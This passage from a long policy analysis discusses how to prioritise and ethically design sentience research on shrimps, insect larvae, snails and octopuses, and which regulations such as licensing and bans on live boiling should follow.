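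A donor choosing only between people and shrimps would pick shrimps, for an expected gain of 100,000. Learning for certain whether shrimps are sentient would add 36,000 to the expected gain, because the donor could switch to people if shrimps were not sentient. But a donor who could also help chickens would choose chickens whatever the study found, so the study would add nothing. It could still be useful to a ministry responsible for shrimp farms, which has to make decisions about shrimps in any case.

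### The cost of waiting

Animals may suffer while researchers work. Suppose the harm and the cost of the rule are spread evenly over ten years, and the imperfect test takes two. At p = 0.1, the ministry would not have acted without the test, so the delay only shortens the period in which it can use the result, and the value of the test falls from 4.6 to 3.7. At p = 0.5, an instant result would be slightly useful, but waiting two years for it is worse than acting immediately. Acting immediately is worth 30, while waiting for the test and then deciding is worth only about 25.

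Hagiwara and colleagues call the value that remains after such a delay the "expected value of delayed sample information". In their illustrative calculations for chemicals, speed mattered a great deal, even when the faster test reduced uncertainty less. A faster but less accurate test can also be worth more for shrimps. At p = 0.1, a perfect answer that took five years would be worth 4.0, while the imperfect test would be worth 4.1 if it took one year. Cheap, quick tests also let a funder cover more species with the same budget.

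The ministry can often avoid the losses from waiting by taking precautions during the study. At p = 0.5, it could introduce the slaughter rule now and drop it if the shrimps failed the test. The study would then produce a small gain instead of a loss from the delay. At p = 0.1, the full rule is not worth its cost, but a cheaper measure might be. If colder ice slurry prevented 30 units of harm at a cost of 2, it would be worth introducing immediately. The test would then be worth 3.6 instead of 4.6, because the shrimps would already have some protection without it.

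Some choices are hard to reverse, especially once an industry has invested in buildings and machinery. Suppose a rule costs 20 if farms can plan for it and 50 if they have to refit. If passing a test raises an animal's probability of sentience to 47%, the rule is justified at the lower cost but not at the higher one. Research on a growing industry is therefore worth more before the farms are built.

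### Shrimps, fly larvae and snails

Nobody can responsibly give penaeid shrimps, black soldier fly larvae or farmed snails a single probability of sentience, so suppose we allow anything from 5% to 50% for each. With H = 100 and C = 20, a conclusive answer is worth between 4 and 16, and the imperfect test between 1 and 11. These ranges are the same for all three animals, so we cannot rank them by probability and must use the number of animals, the available precautions and the timing.

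**Penaeid shrimps** are a strong candidate for early study because farms harvest so many of them. As a rough rule, people planning this research assume that testing one criterion in one species takes about $100,000, or a year of one researcher's time. That is one dollar for every 4.4 million shrimps farmed in a year, so even a small improvement in how farms treat them could justify the expense. Regulators could also act on the result, because electric stunning and colder slurry are already possible.

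It is less obvious whether to study shrimps' sentience or the effectiveness of stunning. Jackson and colleagues describe a way to value information about one uncertain quantity at a time. Suppose stunning still costs 20 and, if shrimps are sentient, is equally likely to prevent 200 units of harm or none.

| Probability that shrimps are sentient | Value of learning whether they are | Value of learning whether stunning works |
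|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 2 | 10 |

A sceptic should therefore want research on sentience, but research on stunning is more useful to someone already convinced. There is good reason to study stunning, since the brain recordings by Somerville's team left doubt about how long a stunned shrimp stays insensible.

The industry that farms **black soldier fly larvae** is still growing, so rules about when and how to kill them would be cheaper to introduce now than later. Clatterbuck estimates that agriculture kills more than a trillion insects a year, though that includes other species. But the larvae meet neither condition for candidature. A study of only their sentience or only their welfare needs might change nothing, so a funder should plan the two together.

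**Farmed snails** are probably a smaller case because far fewer of them are affected, but repeating the 1982 trace conditioning test with a light should be fairly cheap. As with larvae, a funder would need to pair the test with research on the snails' welfare.

A study is worth more if its result also applies to other species. Clatterbuck asks whether the probabilities of sentience in different invertebrates are independent. If five species each had an independent 10% chance of being sentient, there would be a 41% chance that at least one was. If they had all inherited sentience from a common ancestor or all lacked it, that chance would be 10%, but a good study of one species would also be evidence about the other four. The probabilities for fly larvae and mealworms are probably partly linked. This is a reason to choose experiments that test a shared brain structure as well as the behaviour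 of one species.

### Existing rankings of studies

One recent ranking of studies on whiteleg shrimps uses the eight criteria from LSE's 2021 review. It ranks motivational trade-offs, flexible self-protection and associative learning highest, followed by the two criteria concerning painkillers. Nociceptors, integrative brain regions and the connections between them come last. Shrimps probably have all three, as do many other animals, so finding them would barely change the probability of sentience. Tracing nerves is also slow and usually requires killing the shrimps.

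Analgesia preference is only a medium priority in this ranking, although it would be the most persuasive result. Researchers can't test whether an injured shrimp prefers the place where it received a painkiller until they know that shrimps can learn about places. A learning experiment is therefore worth doing first, even if its result would change few minds. This seems right, but self-protection should rank lower. Even rats without the upper brain can do it, so a shrimp rubbing a wound would be weaker evidence than one accepting more heat for better food. The best argument for testing self-protection early is that the test is quick and cheap.

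Rethink Priorities' *Next Steps in Invertebrate Welfare, Part 1* gives an older and broader list. The research organisation had looked for 53 possible indicators of consciousness in 12 groups of invertebrates, and found no evidence either way for 43.6% of the combinations of indicator and group. It identified motivational trade-offs as the most neglected indicator. It wanted to add snails, penaeid shrimps, the insects that people eat, bivalves, silkworms and krill, among other animals.

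Unlike the shrimp ranking, this list includes nociceptors and central processing among its priorities, because many experts think pain is impossible without them. Both positions can be reasonable. Testing for an essential feature is useful if there is a fair chance that the animal lacks it and if finding that out would change what people do. That might be true of an already protected animal with a very simple nervous system, but it is less true of whiteleg shrimps, which almost certainly detect some kinds of damage. The 43.6% is also a poor guide to how much research is needed, because filling many of those gaps would not affect any decision.

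### Whether the evidence supports any probabilities

Bob Fischer, who helped refine the eight criteria, doubts that anyone can assign meaningful probabilities of sentience to most arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans. He thinks the evidence is so sparse that even rough estimates mostly reflect the modeller's choices. He favours work on farmed insects and insects used in research because several kinds of behavioural and neural evidence support sentience in some insects, while nothing comparable exists for springtails (tiny soil animals), mites or nematodes. His preference does not depend on thinking that fly larvae are ten or a hundred times more likely to be sentient than springtails.

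Fischer helps run the Arthropoda Foundation, which funds insect welfare science. Its priorities are humane slaughter, nutrition and living conditions, and practical ways to assess welfare. He argues that this work can improve conditions immediately, and that it trains the scientists and develops the methods needed to study smaller animals later.

Researchers who do use numbers disagree about publishing them. *Estimating Invertebrate Sentience* reports that the four members of the Rethink Priorities team, including Waldhorn and Davis, were evenly split over whether publishing numerical estimates was a good idea. They eventually published an unofficial opinion piece in which each could explain their view, and two of them gave estimates.

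Fischer's objection is convincing against anyone who would rank shrimps above larvae because a model gave 8.3 for one and 7.9 for the other, but it does not show that the reasoning is useless. Whatever the probability is, a study has no value if every possible result leads to the same decision. The range from 5% to 50% was also useful because it showed that probability could not separate the three animals. A harder problem for Fischer is that preferring animals for which some evidence already exists can leave neglected animals unstudied. There was once no good evidence about fly larvae either. Even so, a first study of springtails would be less useful at present than one of farmed larvae, because nobody has a practical way to protect springtails even if they can suffer.

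Clatterbuck describes how aversion to ambiguity, a dislike of acting on unknown odds, can be a reason for research. Someone with this aversion can avoid spending money on shrimp welfare or can pay to learn more about shrimps. Clatterbuck expects research on small invertebrates to be more valuable than research on chickens, because the remaining doubt about chickens is too small to change many decisions.

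### How much an animal can suffer

Buhler (2026), in *Discussions of (p)sentience of small animals miss the point*, argues that people comparing species should worry less about the probability of sentience and more about welfare range, meaning how good or bad an animal's experiences can be. Someone could be certain that shrimps and insects feel pain and still think they feel too little for their numbers to outweigh the suffering of pigs. Buhler does not claim that small animals have small welfare ranges, but he thinks people on both sides need to support their assumptions about welfare ranges with something other than evidence of sentience.

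Derek Shiller replied that nobody has a good theory of how nerve cells produce welfare, so it would be unreasonable to be confident that simple brains have small welfare ranges. He thinks a shrimp's small brain makes it more likely that the shrimp feels nothing, but not much more likely that it has only faint feelings. Buhler agreed that we can infer little about intensity from the evidence, but objected that Shiller's conclusion depends on what we should assume before looking at evidence. Not knowing how a shrimp's welfare compares with a person's may be a reason to suspend judgement rather than assign a substantial probability to their welfare ranges being similar.

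In the formula, Buhler's question is about H. Suppose H is equally likely to be 100 or 1 if shrimps are sentient, and the rule still costs 20. If shrimps are certainly sentient, learning which figure is right is worth 9.5, because it could stop the ministry from adopting an expensive rule that achieves almost nothing. At p = 0.1, learning this is worth nothing, since even the higher figure would not justify the rule, but learning whether shrimps are sentient would still be worth about 3. Buhler's question therefore matters more as the evidence of sentience gets stronger, and it matters to a donor comparing shrimps with pigs however strong that evidence is.

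Welfare ranges are also much harder to investigate. Buhler himself thinks that estimating them reliably may be far harder than finding out which animals are sentient. An experiment can measure how much heat a shrimp will tolerate to get food, which shows how strongly it wants the food relative to avoiding the heat. But no one knows how to use that result to compare the shrimp's pain with a pig's. A study has little value if it cannot answer its question, even when the question is important.

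### A ranking that does not depend on the numbers

A funder without probabilities can still compare two animals by checking whether one does at least as well as the other on every consideration that matters. Penaeid shrimps rank above snails on the number of animals, the precautions available and the experiments on related species that researchers could adapt. The next experiment might cost less for snails, but that is a small advantage when farms harvest hundreds of billions of shrimps. Snails rank above nematode worms because laboratories would have little idea what to do differently if they had evidence that worms can suffer.

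Whether to study shrimps or fly larvae first remains open. Farms already kill shrimps in enormous numbers by methods that regulators could change now. Research on larvae could influence an industry that is still being built, and the findings may also help with mealworms. A funder with enough money should start both projects, beginning with place learning in shrimps and with the brains of larvae at the age when farms kill them. If there is money for only one, shrimps are the safer choice for a funder who wants a result that regulators can use soon, but larvae are the better choice where a government is about to approve large new farms.

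## Designing experiments that limit the harm they may cause

Some of the most informative tests for suffering may also cause it. For example, to test whether a shrimp values a painkiller, a researcher must first do something to it that would make it suffer if shrimps can suffer.

The law often does not protect these animals. UK research law covers octopuses but not shrimps, insects or snails. Investigation priorities are at particular risk, because their classification is a reason to experiment on them, while the lack of evidence that they are sentient helps to keep them without legal protection.

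### Replacement, reduction and refinement

In 1959, William Russell and Rex Burch proposed three principles for humane research on animals. Replacement means using something other than live animals where possible. Reduction means using no more animals than the question requires, and refinement means changing procedures and housing so that the animals suffer less. Laboratories already widely apply these principles to vertebrates. In 2023, Crump and colleagues, including Birch, recommended them to insect researchers too.

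Replacement is the hardest to apply in sentience research, because no computer model or dish of cells can show whether shrimps feel pain. Switching to a different species may only move the risk to an animal with less legal protection. Crump and colleagues advise against a blanket policy of replacing vertebrates with insects. But researchers can sometimes use existing data instead of running a new experiment, or use tissue from dead animals for part of the work.

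### Looking for a gentler test

The least harmful option is to check whether someone has already collected the evidence. When Read and Nityananda doubted the bumblebee heat study, they reanalysed its data instead of heating more bees. Reanalysis is possible only if researchers share their raw data.

If new experiments are necessary, many can reward animals with food instead of injuring them. Birch describes a test of working memory in which a bee sees a colour at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and must choose the branch with the matching colour. In reversal learning, the researcher switches which of two cues leads to a reward, and honeybees and bumblebees adapt quickly. There is some evidence that people need conscious perception to learn such reversals. Researchers can also look for play, such as bumblebees rolling small balls without a reward.

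Even trade-off tests can be done without causing pain. Schnell and colleagues describe an experiment in which octopuses had to handle an unfamiliar transparent box to reach the crab inside. They suggest varying the food to see whether octopuses will accept more novelty or effort for a better meal.

A good memory does not show that anything feels good or bad to an animal. Even a gentle test can be unpleasant if the researcher handles the animal roughly or keeps it hungry so that it will work for food. In a judgement-bias test, giving bees an unexpected drop of sugar is kinder than stressing them.

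Researchers can also study animals that people would have injured or killed anyway. *Grinding as a slaughter method for farmed black soldier fly* examines how the size of the larvae and of the holes in the grinder's plate affect the chance of instant death. Farms rear at least 200 billion of these larvae a year, so researchers don't need to breed extra ones to test a slaughter method. Researchers who use animals that are already injured do not control when or how badly the animals were hurt. They must also avoid paying for injuries that would not otherwise have happened, or keeping a dying animal alive to finish a test.

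When only an unpleasant stimulus will answer the question, it should be mild, brief and escapable. Bitter quinine put cuttlefish off their favourite prey for at least 72 hours without injuring them. In one experiment, octopuses received a mild electric shock only if they touched a coloured ball, so they could avoid further shocks by leaving it alone. Letting an animal escape also makes the result more informative, because its choice to stay or leave shows how much it minds the stimulus.

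### How many animals to use and when to stop

Using too few animals can be as wasteful as using too many. Suppose a researcher compares two groups and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance threshold. A common rule of thumb gives the number needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Each group needs about 16 animals if d is 1 and about 64 if d is 0.5. A researcher who used only 16 per group when d was 0.5 would have less than a one in three chance of detecting the difference, and might hurt 32 animals without learning anything.

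The Insect Welfare Research Society, an academic group of entomologists, animal welfare scientists and ethicists, publishes guides to these calculations. Few entomologists seem to report using them. *Identifying trends in reporting on the ethical treatment of insects in research* (Perl, Kissinger and Godfrey, 2025) sampled 1,359 papers and found none that reported any method of reducing the number of insects used.

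The researcher should also decide in advance when to stop. Stopping as soon as the results are significant can spare the remaining animals, but the early checks should be planned, and each should use a stricter threshold than usual. Five checks at the usual threshold raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. Each animal also needs its own stopping rule, such as ending the trial if the animal begins to injure itself.

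### Pain relief and a humane death

Eisemann's team advised inactivating an insect's nervous system before injuring it, as Wigglesworth had recommended in 1980. They thought this made insects easier to handle, guarded against the remaining possibility of pain and helped experimenters keep a respectful attitude. Researchers cannot follow this advice while measuring a response to injury, because an insect with an inactive nervous system would not respond. But it applies to surgery, taking tissue samples and killing the insect afterwards.

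Drugs that work in mammals or fish may not work in other animals. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, injected acetic acid into one leg of each crab. The crabs rubbed the leg and held it off the floor, and some shed it. Morphine changed their behaviour in other ways but did not reduce these responses. Schnell and colleagues report that the fish anaesthetic MS-222 failed to anaesthetise cuttlefish and caused them a strong stress response. Magnesium chloride and ethanol have worked in several cephalopods.

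A drug may stop an animal from moving without stopping it from feeling. Researchers therefore need evidence that a drug works in the species they are studying before they rely on it for pain relief or a painless death. In insects, some painkillers affect movement and learning, so it may be best to give these drugs after taking measurements.

### Crook's octopus experiment

Robyn Crook's 2021 experiment on Bock's pygmy octopuses used a place-preference test, a common test for pain in mice and rats (Scientific American, *Octopus ‘Teachers’ Demonstrate They Feel Emotional Pain*). Each octopus first spent 15 minutes exploring a tank with a spotted chamber at one end and a striped chamber at the other, so Crook could see which chamber it preferred.

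The next day she lightly sedated the octopus, injected one arm, let the animal recover and shut it in one of the chambers for 20 minutes. After a rest she sedated it again, gave it another injection and shut it in the other chamber. Five or six hours later, she again let it move freely between the two chambers.

The painful injection was a tiny amount of 0.5% acetic acid, about a tenth the strength of vinegar. Crook compared it with salt water and tested whether the local anaesthetic lidocaine changed its effect.

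| Octopuses | Injection before the less-liked chamber | Injection before the favourite chamber | Later preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Salt water | Acid | Avoided the old favourite (p = 0.003) |
| 7 | Salt water | Salt water | No significant change |
| 7 | Lidocaine | Acid | Preferred the lidocaine chamber (p = 0.005) |
| 7 | Lidocaine | Salt water | No significant change |

The groups that received lidocaine went into their favourite chamber first, so that the acid had time to hurt before the lidocaine relieved it. The other groups went first into the chamber they liked less.

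The octopuses that received acid groomed the injected spot for the full 20 minutes, but not after lidocaine. Crook also made recordings from octopuses she had already killed. In these recordings, acid in the arm set off more than 30 minutes of activity in the nerves leading to the brain, and lidocaine quickly stopped it.

The octopuses' avoidance of the chamber is hard to explain as a reflex. They were sedated and outside the chamber when Crook injected them, and they had at least 15 minutes to recover before they went in. They seem to have connected the chamber with an unpleasant state that continued after the injection.

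Schnell and colleagues accept that the octopuses learned to avoid the chamber associated with acid, and that lidocaine affected their behaviour and nerves. They are less sure that the octopuses valued the relief. An octopus that avoids one end of a tank will usually spend more time at the other end, whatever happened there. By contrast, D'Angelo (2021) reports in *Octopuses Have Affective Pain Experience* that Jeffrey Mogil, a pain researcher who was not involved in the study, said "there's just no way to argue with any of this".

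To rule this out, Crook needed a group that received acid before the favourite chamber and salt water instead of lidocaine before the other chamber. If those octopuses had changed their preference just as much, the lidocaine could not have been the reason. Because this group was missing, Schnell and colleagues have only medium confidence that octopuses meet the criterion on analgesia preference, so their count for octopuses fell from seven criteria to six.

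Adding the group would have meant hurting about seven more octopuses, but settling the question now would probably mean hurting two new groups, one given lidocaine and one not. Reduction should therefore apply to the whole series of experiments needed to answer a question, not to each experiment separately.

Crook took the precautions of calculating her sample sizes in advance and following the European Union's rules on cephalopods, although no formal approval process applied to her in the United States. But the eight octopuses in the first acid group never received lidocaine. Giving it to them after they left the chamber might have shortened their pain, but it would have required a third sedation and might have affected what they had learned.

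### What a gentler experiment would have missed

A judgement-bias test could have shown whether octopuses have something like good and bad moods, but not whether an injury continues to bother them. A brief, escapable shock could have shown that they learn to avoid a place, but earlier experiments had already shown this. Lidocaine would also have had nothing to relieve, because the shock would already have stopped.

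Crook might have been able to test for relief in octopuses that already had wounds, by giving them lidocaine before placing them in one chamber and salt water before the other. She could not have controlled the age or severity of the wounds, and might have needed more animals to get a clear result, but she would not have had to injure any of them. An even weaker acid might also have been enough, and she could have checked this with a small pilot study.

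The evidence about relief was therefore the hardest part to get gently. It was also the part that the missing group left uncertain.

### What guidelines, committees and journals ask for

The Insect Welfare Research Society's *Guidelines for Protecting and Promoting Insect Welfare in Research* (2024) cover the capture, transport, housing and feeding of insects, as well as invasive procedures, pain relief and killing. The society first issued the guidelines in 2023, revises them annually and now lists a 2026 edition. Barrett and colleagues explain that they are mainly for researchers who have already decided to use live animals and want to treat them better. The advice is general because insects are so varied, and researchers have to adapt it to the species they study. Eleven specialists wrote separate guidelines for decapods.

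Crump and colleagues emphasise changes that help both insects and researchers. For example, students could use photographs for part of their insect collections instead of killing insects. This approach is sensible, but it leaves out the hardest cases, such as studies that need injured insects. Crump and colleagues call for such studies themselves when they ask for more research on neglected signs of pain, such as whether injured insects give themselves painkillers.

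British ethics committees increasingly review insect research, although the law does not require it. The Royal Entomological Society (2026) reports that a survey by Jess Stokes, Bob Fischer and Meghan Barrett found that 51.6% of responding UK institutions required some form of review. The true share may be lower, because institutions that review insect research may have been more likely to reply. Of the researchers who responded, 44.6% thought review improved research quality and 39.6% thought it made no difference. Some worried about paperwork and restrictions on their work.

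The RSPCA's *Ethical review of non-ASPA animal use* (2026) advises committees on research that falls outside the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act. It recommends that they give animals the benefit of the doubt, check the latest evidence of sentience, make sure no alternative would work, and include members who will challenge assumptions and speak for the animals. A committee reviewing a sentience test should also include someone who understands statistics. Leaving out a control group can be as serious a welfare problem as using a strong acid, because animals may be harmed for results that can't be interpreted.

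Journals can put pressure on researchers whose institutions have no such committee. *Editorial on Animal and Plant Ethics in Research* (Iossa, Contador and colleagues, 2026) requires authors submitting to *Methods in Ecology and Evolution* to consider animal welfare from planning to publication and to explain why the benefits outweigh the harm. The editors may reject a paper even if a local ethics board approved the work. The journal *Animal Behaviour* publishes ASAB and the Animal Behavior Society's *Guidelines for the treatment of nonhuman animals in behavioural research and teaching*. These guidelines, updated in January 2026, cover the choice of species and the number of animals.

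Such policies can affect what researchers report. Perl and colleagues found that the share of insect papers with a statement about the ethical treatment of the animals rose from 0% to 8% over 20 years, largely because of the journal *Animal Behaviour*. But 84% of papers that involved significant handling or death did not report using an anaesthetic. Journal editors also see the work only after any harm to the animals has been done, so their policies cannot replace a committee that reviews the plan beforehand.

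### Whether harming a few can protect many

The usual justification for harmful sentience research is that a few animals suffer so that many more can be spared. Suppose an experiment hurts 50 shrimps and has a one in a million chance of leading to a reform that prevents similar pain in a billion. On average, the experiment prevents pain in 1,000 shrimps. If the chance is one in 100 million, it prevents pain in only 10, fewer than the 50 it hurts.

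The probability that shrimps are sentient does not affect the comparison between the suffering an experiment causes and the suffering a reform prevents, because both are zero if shrimps feel nothing. The comparison depends on whether the result will change how people treat shrimps, so a painful test is hardest to defend when the people in charge are likely to ignore the result.

Crook's experiment is a mixed case by this standard. Divernet's *Time to consider octopus feelings* reports that her laboratory wanted to provide strong evidence for regulating the humane use of cephalopods. But octopuses would probably have met the 2021 review's threshold of five criteria without her results, and UK research law already covered them, so the experiment probably made little difference to British law. It may have persuaded people elsewhere. It also gave researchers and vets good evidence that lidocaine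 works on injured octopuses, which could directly benefit other octopuses.

Some people would object to an experiment even if the numbers were favourable. In *Entomology beyond research and education*, Elizabeth Bello explains that animal welfare theories allow people to trade an animal's interests for goals such as knowledge, provided they treat the animal humanely. Animal rights theories hold that people should never violate some basic interests for such goals. The shrimps in an experiment do not agree to take part, and they gain nothing if other shrimps later die less painfully. Medical ethics addresses a similar concern by generally allowing researchers to expose patients who cannot consent to a study, and will not benefit from it, to only minimal risk.

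Refusing every harmful experiment has a drawback too. Birch warns against "pockets of ignorance", in which people prefer not to know whether the animals they use can suffer. If lawmakers will not protect shrimps without better evidence, refusing to collect it may leave hundreds of billions of them unprotected. But lawmakers could act on the evidence they already have, so their unwillingness to do so does not by itself justify hurting more animals.

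Schnell and colleagues ask whether further invasive research on cephalopods is justifiable, and say researchers should weigh the likely benefits, including those to the animals, against the harm. For octopuses, the case for another acid experiment is weak, because they are already clear sentience candidates. The case is stronger for penaeid shrimps, but only after researchers have tried gentler tests and a regulator has a decision to make.

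Some experiments can avoid the objection that the animals gain nothing. If a farm is going to cut the eyestalks off its breeding shrimps anyway, researchers could give half of them a local anaesthetic and compare how the two groups behave. If the drug works, the treated shrimps will be better off than without the experiment. The others will be no worse off, provided the researchers only watch them and do not ask the farm to cut extra shrimps.

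## Setting the duties that go with each category

People go on farming, cooking and poisoning animals while researchers investigate whether those animals can suffer. Anyone who puts a sentience candidate at risk must consider which precautions would be proportionate, and society must then decide which to require. For an investigation priority, the main duty is to gather better evidence urgently, and Birch thinks the industry that wants to use the animal should pay for the research.

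| | Sentience candidate | Investigation priority |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Consider proportionate precautions and reach a decision | Improve the evidence urgently |
| Who bears it | Anyone whose decisions put the animal at risk, then the public and politicians | Above all, the companies that profit from the animal |
| Farms with no existing welfare rules | Licence and code of good practice | Licence and code of good practice |
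| Slaughter | Ban methods that needlessly prolong or intensify suffering | Follow the code |

Birch sets four tests for a proportionate precaution. The precaution must be acceptable in principle, do enough about the risk, go no further than is reasonably necessary, and be consistent with how people treat comparable risks. For example, he expects a citizens' panel to reject a ban on pesticides because it would go further than necessary.

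### Live boiling

The philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote in 2007 that it is not wrong to ignore the suffering of invertebrates, and he suspected that most ordinary people would agree. His suspicion looks doubtful for crabs and lobsters. Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) reports a YouGov poll in which almost 80% of the British public thought it unacceptable to boil these animals alive if they feel pain.

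Boiling does not kill these animals quickly. Fregin and Bickmeyer recorded intense nervous activity that began when the animals entered boiling water and lasted up to two and a half minutes. Roth and Øines heated crabs gradually to find the temperature at which they stopped responding, then calculated that a crab in boiling water would take about two and a half minutes to reach that temperature.

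A trained person can kill a crab within about ten seconds by spiking its two main nerve centres, or a lobster by cutting along its chain of ganglia. Electric stunning may help, but nobody is sure that it makes the animal unconscious. Stunned lobsters and crayfish had seizure-like nervous activity and then did not respond to touch for ten to sixty minutes. When researchers boiled stunned crayfish, the nervous response was much weaker but did not disappear. Birch therefore recommends stunning the animal, killing it mechanically and then boiling it. He would also require a day's training.

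Switzerland and New Zealand ban boiling live crustaceans without stunning them, and FoodNavigator's *Why live boiling crustaceans is set to be banned in the UK* (2026) also lists Norway. Two New York City council members have introduced a bill to stop restaurants from doing it, according to Species Unite's *No Animal Deserves to Be Boiled Alive*.

UK law is less clear. England's 2015 rules on killing animals cover invertebrates and forbid causing them "avoidable pain, distress or suffering". Birch thought in 2024 that these rules arguably made live boiling illegal already, but that prosecution was unlikely because the wording was so ambiguous. Campaigners put a similar argument to Defra, the ministry responsible for animal welfare, and threatened to sue. In December 2025 the government promised guidance clarifying that live boiling "is not an acceptable killing method".

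The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans* points out that the government had not changed the law, although The Independent's *Boiling live lobsters to be banned in animal rights reforms* presented the plan as a ban and FoodNavigator reported a target date of 2030. In January 2026, the shellfish industry complained in SAGB's *crustacean welfare statement* that nobody had told businesses or consumers what the existing rules meant in practice.

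Wales has similar rules. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026), the Animal Law Foundation and others wrote to the Welsh government asking it to issue its own guidance. They argued that live boiling must already be unlawful because quicker methods exist, which makes the suffering avoidable. Their reasoning is persuasive, but guidance would be less secure than an explicit ban because a court could read the rules differently. In July 2026, more than four years after Parliament recognised crabs as sentient, cooks still had no clear rule to follow, which falls short of Birch's duty to reach a decision.

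### Octopus farming

Birch generally prefers regulating new kinds of farming to banning them. If people accept farming pigs and chickens under decent welfare standards, they should probably apply equivalent standards to other animals to be consistent. He makes an exception for octopuses because he doubts that any farm could meet such standards.

Octopuses are almost always solitary and become aggressive when kept together. Their soft skin injures easily, and under stress they sometimes eat their own arms. Aquariums keep each one in its own tank, with shelter and things to explore, but a farm that did this would be unlikely to make money. Birch adds that octopuses are predators that eat other marine animals, so farming them is not a sustainable way to produce protein. The same objection would apply to salmon farms, so his case for banning octopus farming rests mainly on welfare.

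When Birch wrote his book, companies were trying to start octopus farms in Spain, Japan, Mexico, Chile and China, but the industry barely existed. A ban at that stage costs far less than closing working farms. Washington State and California banned octopus farming in 2024, and California also banned the sale of farmed octopus. In the UK, the Animal Welfare Act still did not cover octopuses in 2026, as Crustacean Compassion's *Join the #PodSquad* notes, so the Act's offence of causing unnecessary suffering would not protect farmed octopuses.

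### Licences for new farms

For other animals without welfare rules, Birch proposes a licensing scheme. He compares it to drug safety, where companies pay for trials of their own products. But in farming, the welfare risks come from how a company rears, transports and kills the animals, so inspectors have to examine the whole process.

A company that wanted to sell insect protein, for example, would have to follow a code of good practice and accept inspections. If no recognised code existed, it would have to pay for one. Defra, not the company, would choose the independent experts who wrote it. The company would have to give them full access to its farm and make the changes they required. It could remove commercially sensitive details from the published version of the code. Citizens' panels would help design the scheme but not decide individual applications.

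Birch insists on independent experts because people in the shellfish industry have told him that cutting off shrimps' eyestalks is acceptable, since nobody has "proof" that it causes suffering. If people in the industry wrote the code, it would probably allow any practice that scientists had not studied.

The scheme has three gaps. The first company to farm a species would pay for a code that its competitors could use for free, so later applicants should repay a share. Birch describes the scheme as applying to new farming operations, but most farmed shrimps live on existing farms. Those farms should have to join after a transition period, or the scheme would protect them from new competitors without regulating their methods. Finally, Birch sets no deadline for the research, although laws on chemicals often do.

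The scheme also applies only to farming. Tarantulas and nematode worms are affected mostly by pet owners and laboratory scientists, so the money for research on these animals would have to come from outside farming. A small levy on the exotic pet trade could fund the work on tarantulas.

### Writing a code with little evidence

Many investigation priorities are not classed as sentience candidates because nobody knows enough to design precautions for them. Birch warns against guessing at precautions, yet he would require people who farm these beings to follow a code of good practice, which is a list of precautions.

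Doing the research before writing the code would resolve this conflict. If a company paid for good studies of what harms fly larvae, the experts could base the code on those studies. The larvae would then meet the second condition for candidature, and the only remaining question would be whether there is a realistic possibility that they are sentient.

But Birch expects a code to cost tens of thousands, while people planning shrimp research assume about $100,000 to test a single criterion in one species. The first version of a code would therefore probably have to rely on existing evidence. It should begin with measures that would help under most assumptions about what the animals feel:

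- **Fast killing.** If a machine destroys a larva's whole body almost instantly, the larva has little time to suffer, whatever it is capable of feeling. Birch thinks shredding may be the best method available for insects.
- **Avoiding extreme heat.** Fruit fly larvae have nerve pathways that respond to intense heat, so there is already some reason not to boil or steam larvae alive. In 2023 one company described rapid steaming as humane without citing any evidence.
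- **Keeping fewer animals.** A limit on numbers reduces the possible harm without anyone having to know what larvae like. It could have side effects, however, if feed companies replaced the larvae with wild-caught fish.

Other measures that sound kind are riskier. A 2013 report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization suggested freezing insects to reduce their suffering, but slow freezing may increase it. Crabs and lobsters take more than an hour to die in a home freezer, and crabs shed limbs during freezing.

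Killing larvae earlier, when they are less likely to be sentient, is another possible precaution, but it could backfire. In an invented example, a farm kills its larvae either at full weight after 14 days or at half weight after 12 days, and produces the same amount of protein either way.

| | Full weight | Half weight |
|---|---|---|
| Larvae killed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Probability that they are sentient when killed | 20% | 12% |
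| Expected number of sentient larvae killed | 200 | 240 |
| Total days lived on the farm | 14,000 | 24,000 |

Each young larva is much less likely to be sentient, but the expected number of sentient larvae killed still rises. With twice as many larvae, earlier killing reduces that number only if it more than halves the probability of sentience. The larvae also spend more days on the farm in total, which matters if conditions there are bad. The farm would also need twice as many eggs, and so more adult flies, which Birch already counts as sentience candidates.

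Before adding a measure to a first code, experts should ask whether it could plausibly increase suffering. If so, they should wait for evidence before adding it.

### Whether the exact line still matters

Birch thinks that provisional protection for investigation priorities makes it less important exactly where experts draw the line between them and sentience candidates. This is largely true for farms. Adult crickets are candidates and mealworms are investigation priorities, but a company farming both would need the same kind of licence for each, so it would notice little difference if a panel moved crickets down a category.

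The line matters much more outside farming. By Birch's standard, a cook who boils live crabs without considering the alternatives is negligent, but a cook who does the same with live snails is not automatically negligent, because snails are only an investigation priority. The proposed ban on cruel slaughter methods also covers only sentience candidates. Restaurants would not need a farming licence, so the licensing scheme would not protect snails in their kitchens if experts had misclassified them.

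For farmed animals, the main remaining difference between sentience candidates and investigation priorities is what people should do next. People know enough about candidates to debate whether a precaution is worth the burden it imposes, and they can reasonably make lasting rules. Rules for investigation priorities should be provisional, and licensing should fund research that could change them.

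### Whether the duties cost too much

Birch expects companies to object that the experts' demands could ruin them. A shrimp breeder told to stop cutting off eyestalks might say the change would put the farm out of business. The experts could point to farms that seem to manage without the practice, and the breeder could answer that there are few such farms and that copying them would be too risky.

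Companies might also move to countries with weaker rules. Birch replies that governments should encourage innovation that does not put animals at serious risk, so discouraging some other ventures is acceptable. This answers the complaint about innovation but doesn't address relocation. If a fly farm moves abroad and sells its products back to Britain, British companies lose business and the larvae are no better off.

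Without some control on imports, a strict code could move the animals abroad, where inspectors can't check on them. Birch's proposal partly solves this, because it makes the licence a condition for selling the product. A government could require imports to meet the same standards, as California did when it banned the sale of farmed octopus. Trade rules might make this difficult, and inspecting foreign farms would cost money.

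### Whether the duties ask too little

The duties could also be too weak. A rights theorist such as Adenitire might object that licensing a fly farm gives official approval to something that should not happen at all. Birch's framework does not guarantee a ban even if the larvae turn out to be sentient.

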